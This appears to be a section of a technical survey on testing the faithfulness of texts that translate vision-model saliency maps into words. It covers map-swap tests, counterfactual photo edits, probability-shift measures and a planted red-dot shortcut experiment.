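In 44 cases, the verbaliser names the same evidence whether it is given the real map, no map or the inverted map. It's hard to call those texts translations. In the 26 cases at the top left, the real map happens to agree with what the verbaliser writes without a map, but the verbaliser does respond to a map that contradicts it.

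The changed text should also match the new map. If the inverted map marks the tablecloth and the text becomes "it is on a table", the verbaliser has followed the map. If the text becomes "it has pepperoni on it", the new map has changed the text, but the text doesn't describe what the map marks, so the judge should count such cases separately.

The map's format can also interfere with the test. An inverted mask blacks out the pizza but leaves its round outline, from which a verbaliser may still recognise it. Repeating the test with an overlay would show how much this matters. For ZS-A2T, "no map" could mean either the whole photo or no photo. Both would be worth trying, because OPT depends on the picture for more than the map.

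A verbaliser could pass the map-swap test perfectly and still mislead people about the task model, because the map itself may be wrong.

### Removing what the text names

Checking a translation against the task model requires changing the photo and running the model again. If the translation mentions cheese, an image editor can remove the cheese, and the model's answer should change or at least become less certain.

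Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this idea for models that explain their own answers:

1. A vision-language model answers a question about a photo and then explains its answer, citing the most important visual feature.
2. A language model picks out this feature and writes an instruction for changing it.
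3. An image editor changes the feature and should leave the rest of the photo as it was.
4. The vision-language model answers and explains again, and a language model judges the result.

The judge gives 1 point if the new answer fits the edit and 1 point if the new explanation reflects it. The score is the product of the two, so an example passes only if both are right. In one example, a model answered "Rugby" and gave the oval ball as its reason. After the editor replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "Rugby" and described the ball as oval. The kicking tee under the ball might have justified the answer, but not the explanation.

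The researchers ran the test on 120 photos with questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge:

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation fits the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

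Even the best model failed about a third of the tests, but the exact scores depend heavily on the judge. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro for extracting the features and judging the results, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped from 0.67 to 0.56, a drop as large as its lead over the next-best model. Switching the image editor made much less difference.

A failed test is harder to interpret for a translation of a map because the text comes from a different model. The map may have marked the wrong region, or the verbaliser may have described the right region badly. A second edit can help show which error occurred. Suppose the map marks the lid, but the text mentions cheese. If covering the lid changes the answer and removing the cheese doesn't, the verbaliser described the map wrongly. If the map and the text both point to the cheese, and removing it has no effect, the map is probably wrong.

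The judge's second point is also less useful for translations, because only ALBEF's new answer shows how the edit affected ALBEF. After the edit, ZS-A2T would compare OPT's sentences with a photo that has no cheese, so the new text might leave out cheese even if ALBEF had never relied on it.

Editing the photo has one big advantage over covering part of it, because an edit can change a single property. For example, giving the pizza a square crust but the same cheese would test the word "round".

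### Small changes in the answer

Counting changed answers can make almost any explanation look faithful. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one small object from each of several thousand photos and tested eight open models. One of its scores counts an example as a failure only if the answer changes and the model's explanations don't mention the object:

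*score = 1 − share of examples where the answer changes without a mention*

If removing an object changes the answer in 6 out of 100 cases, a model that never mentions the removed object still scores 94%. The actual scores were between 86% and 96%, so we can learn little from them about whether the explanations are faithful.

The researchers therefore prefer a measure that uses the probabilities of all the possible answers. They first calculate how far these move after the edit:

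*shift = ½ · Σ |probability before − probability after|*

If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift is ½ · (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The researchers then correlate the shifts with whether the explanations mention the removed object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a larger shift.

The average correlation was 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered before explaining, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned before answering. Translations also come after the answer, so the first pair of figures is the better comparison. However, a verbaliser describes another model, so it should not be expected to reach the same values.

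This measure would suit ALBEF well because ALBEF chooses from a fixed list of answers. A translation that mentions the cheese would get some credit if removing the cheese lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60, even though the answer stayed "yes".

### Two objections to edited photos

When an editor removes an object from a photo, it can also leave smudges or change the lighting, and the task model may react to those instead of the missing object. To measure this, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* also had the editor process 500 photos with an instruction to preserve the content. When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining, it changed its answer for 3.6% of these photos, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object.

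Damage from editing could explain more than a third of the changed answers, but not the whole effect. Other translation tests of this kind need the same control, especially with an older task model such as ALBEF, which may be more sensitive to small changes in a photo.

*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the 2025 test, added an automatic check of each edit. A program outlines the target object. To pass, an edit must change more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside. The second limit is generous, since an edit could alter a quarter of the background and still pass. However, two people judged 128 of the edits, and one agreed with the program's results about 90% of the time and the other about 95%.

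The other objection is that a photo often contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose ALBEF gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the original pizza photo, 0.93 without the cheese and 0.92 without the crust, but only 0.30 without either. Removing one at a time would suggest that neither mattered, although ALBEF relied on both. Removing them together gives the right result, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing every combination for a text that names five things would take 31 edits.

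A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still answer "car" after an editor removes the headlights from the photo. The 2025 test handles such cases badly because its judge is instructed to treat an unchanged answer as a sign of failure. In EDCT-Bench, an unchanged answer can pass if the rest of the photo still supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite what the editor removed.

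This is fairer, but it lets some false explanations through. The judge considers whether the tyres and windscreen are enough to identify a car, not whether the model used the headlights. A model could cite the headlights without having used them, stop citing them once they are gone, and still pass. Ding and colleagues state that a pass means only that the test found no inconsistency, and doesn't prove anything about the model's internal reasoning.

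The scores remained low even under the fairer rule. EDCT-Bench has 300 tests, including questions about driving and the positions of objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored highest, at 0.60, and the five other models scored between 0.44 and 0.57. The judging looks reasonably sound, since two people agreed on 88 of 100 edits and the automatic score matched their verdict on 83 of those 88. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

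### Planting a red dot

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a task model to rely on a feature they chose, then testing whether the translation reveals it. Zhao and colleagues' test with coloured cubes and balls worked in a similar way. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs. Some learned from normal photos, and the others from a set in which the cat photos had a red dot in the top right corner.

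The researchers then took 20 training images and gave a vision-language model each classifier's masked images and predicted labels. It evaluated each one and scored the classifier's focus from 0 to 5. An image counted as an error if the classifier's prediction was wrong or the score was low. These are the average results for each group of classifiers:

| | Normal photos | Red dot on cats |
|---|---|---|
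| Right answer, high score | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Right answer, low score | 28.7% | 47.1% |
| Wrong answer, high score | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Wrong answer, low score | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total errors | 28.7% | 49.5% |

The verbaliser's scores revealed, at least on average, a problem with the classifiers trained with the dot. Accuracy on these images would hardly have revealed it, because those classifiers still answered correctly 97.6% of the time.

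The paper reports a correlation of −0.70 between the share of errors and the type of training, and interprets this to mean that a classifier with more errors is more likely to have trained on the dot. If normal training counts as 0 and training with the dot as 1, a correlation of −0.70 means the opposite, that classifiers trained with the dot had fewer errors. The paper doesn't give its coding, but the averages in the table support its interpretation, so the researchers probably coded normal training as the higher number. The more natural coding would then give a correlation of +0.70.

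With 31 classifiers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.84. This suggests a real difference between the groups, but it isn't enough to diagnose a single classifier. Each error rate comes from only 20 images, so one image changes it by 5 points. By chance, a normal classifier with a true rate of 29% could easily reach 40%, and a classifier trained with the dot could just as easily fall to 40%. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues don't report how many classifiers were in each group or which scores counted as low.

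The experiment tested the verbaliser's scores but not its words, which is a bigger gap for anyone interested in translations. A low score can show that something is wrong with a classifier, but a faithful translation should mention the red dot. The researchers don't report how often the texts did.

A stricter test would give the same photos with dots to classifiers that had trained on the dot and classifiers that had not, then count how often the texts mention it. If the texts mentioned the dot just as often for both groups, the verbaliser would only be describing a strange object in the photo. The researchers would also need to confirm that the trained classifiers relied on the dot, for example by adding it to photos of dogs and checking whether the answer changed to "cat".

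A red dot is an easy case because almost anyone would find it suspicious. A verbaliser that reports the dot might still leave out the lid of a pizza box, which looks normal next to a pizza.

The tests complement each other, because each one misses errors that another can find:

| Test | Link it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human explanations | None directly | A right answer for an unexpected reason |
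| Weight randomisation | Model to map | A map that depends on the weights but marks the wrong region |
| Covering the marked region | Model to map | Which property of the region mattered, and evidence that other regions duplicate |
| Cited items and coverage | Map to text | Whether the verbaliser would have written the same text without the map |
| Map swap | Map to text | A map that is wrong about the model |
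| Removing the named object | Model to text | Which link failed, evidence that other objects duplicate, and damage from editing |
| Planted cue | Model to text | Less obvious cues that nobody planted |
| Prediction by human readers | Text to reader | Texts that help readers guess the answer without reflecting how the model reached it |
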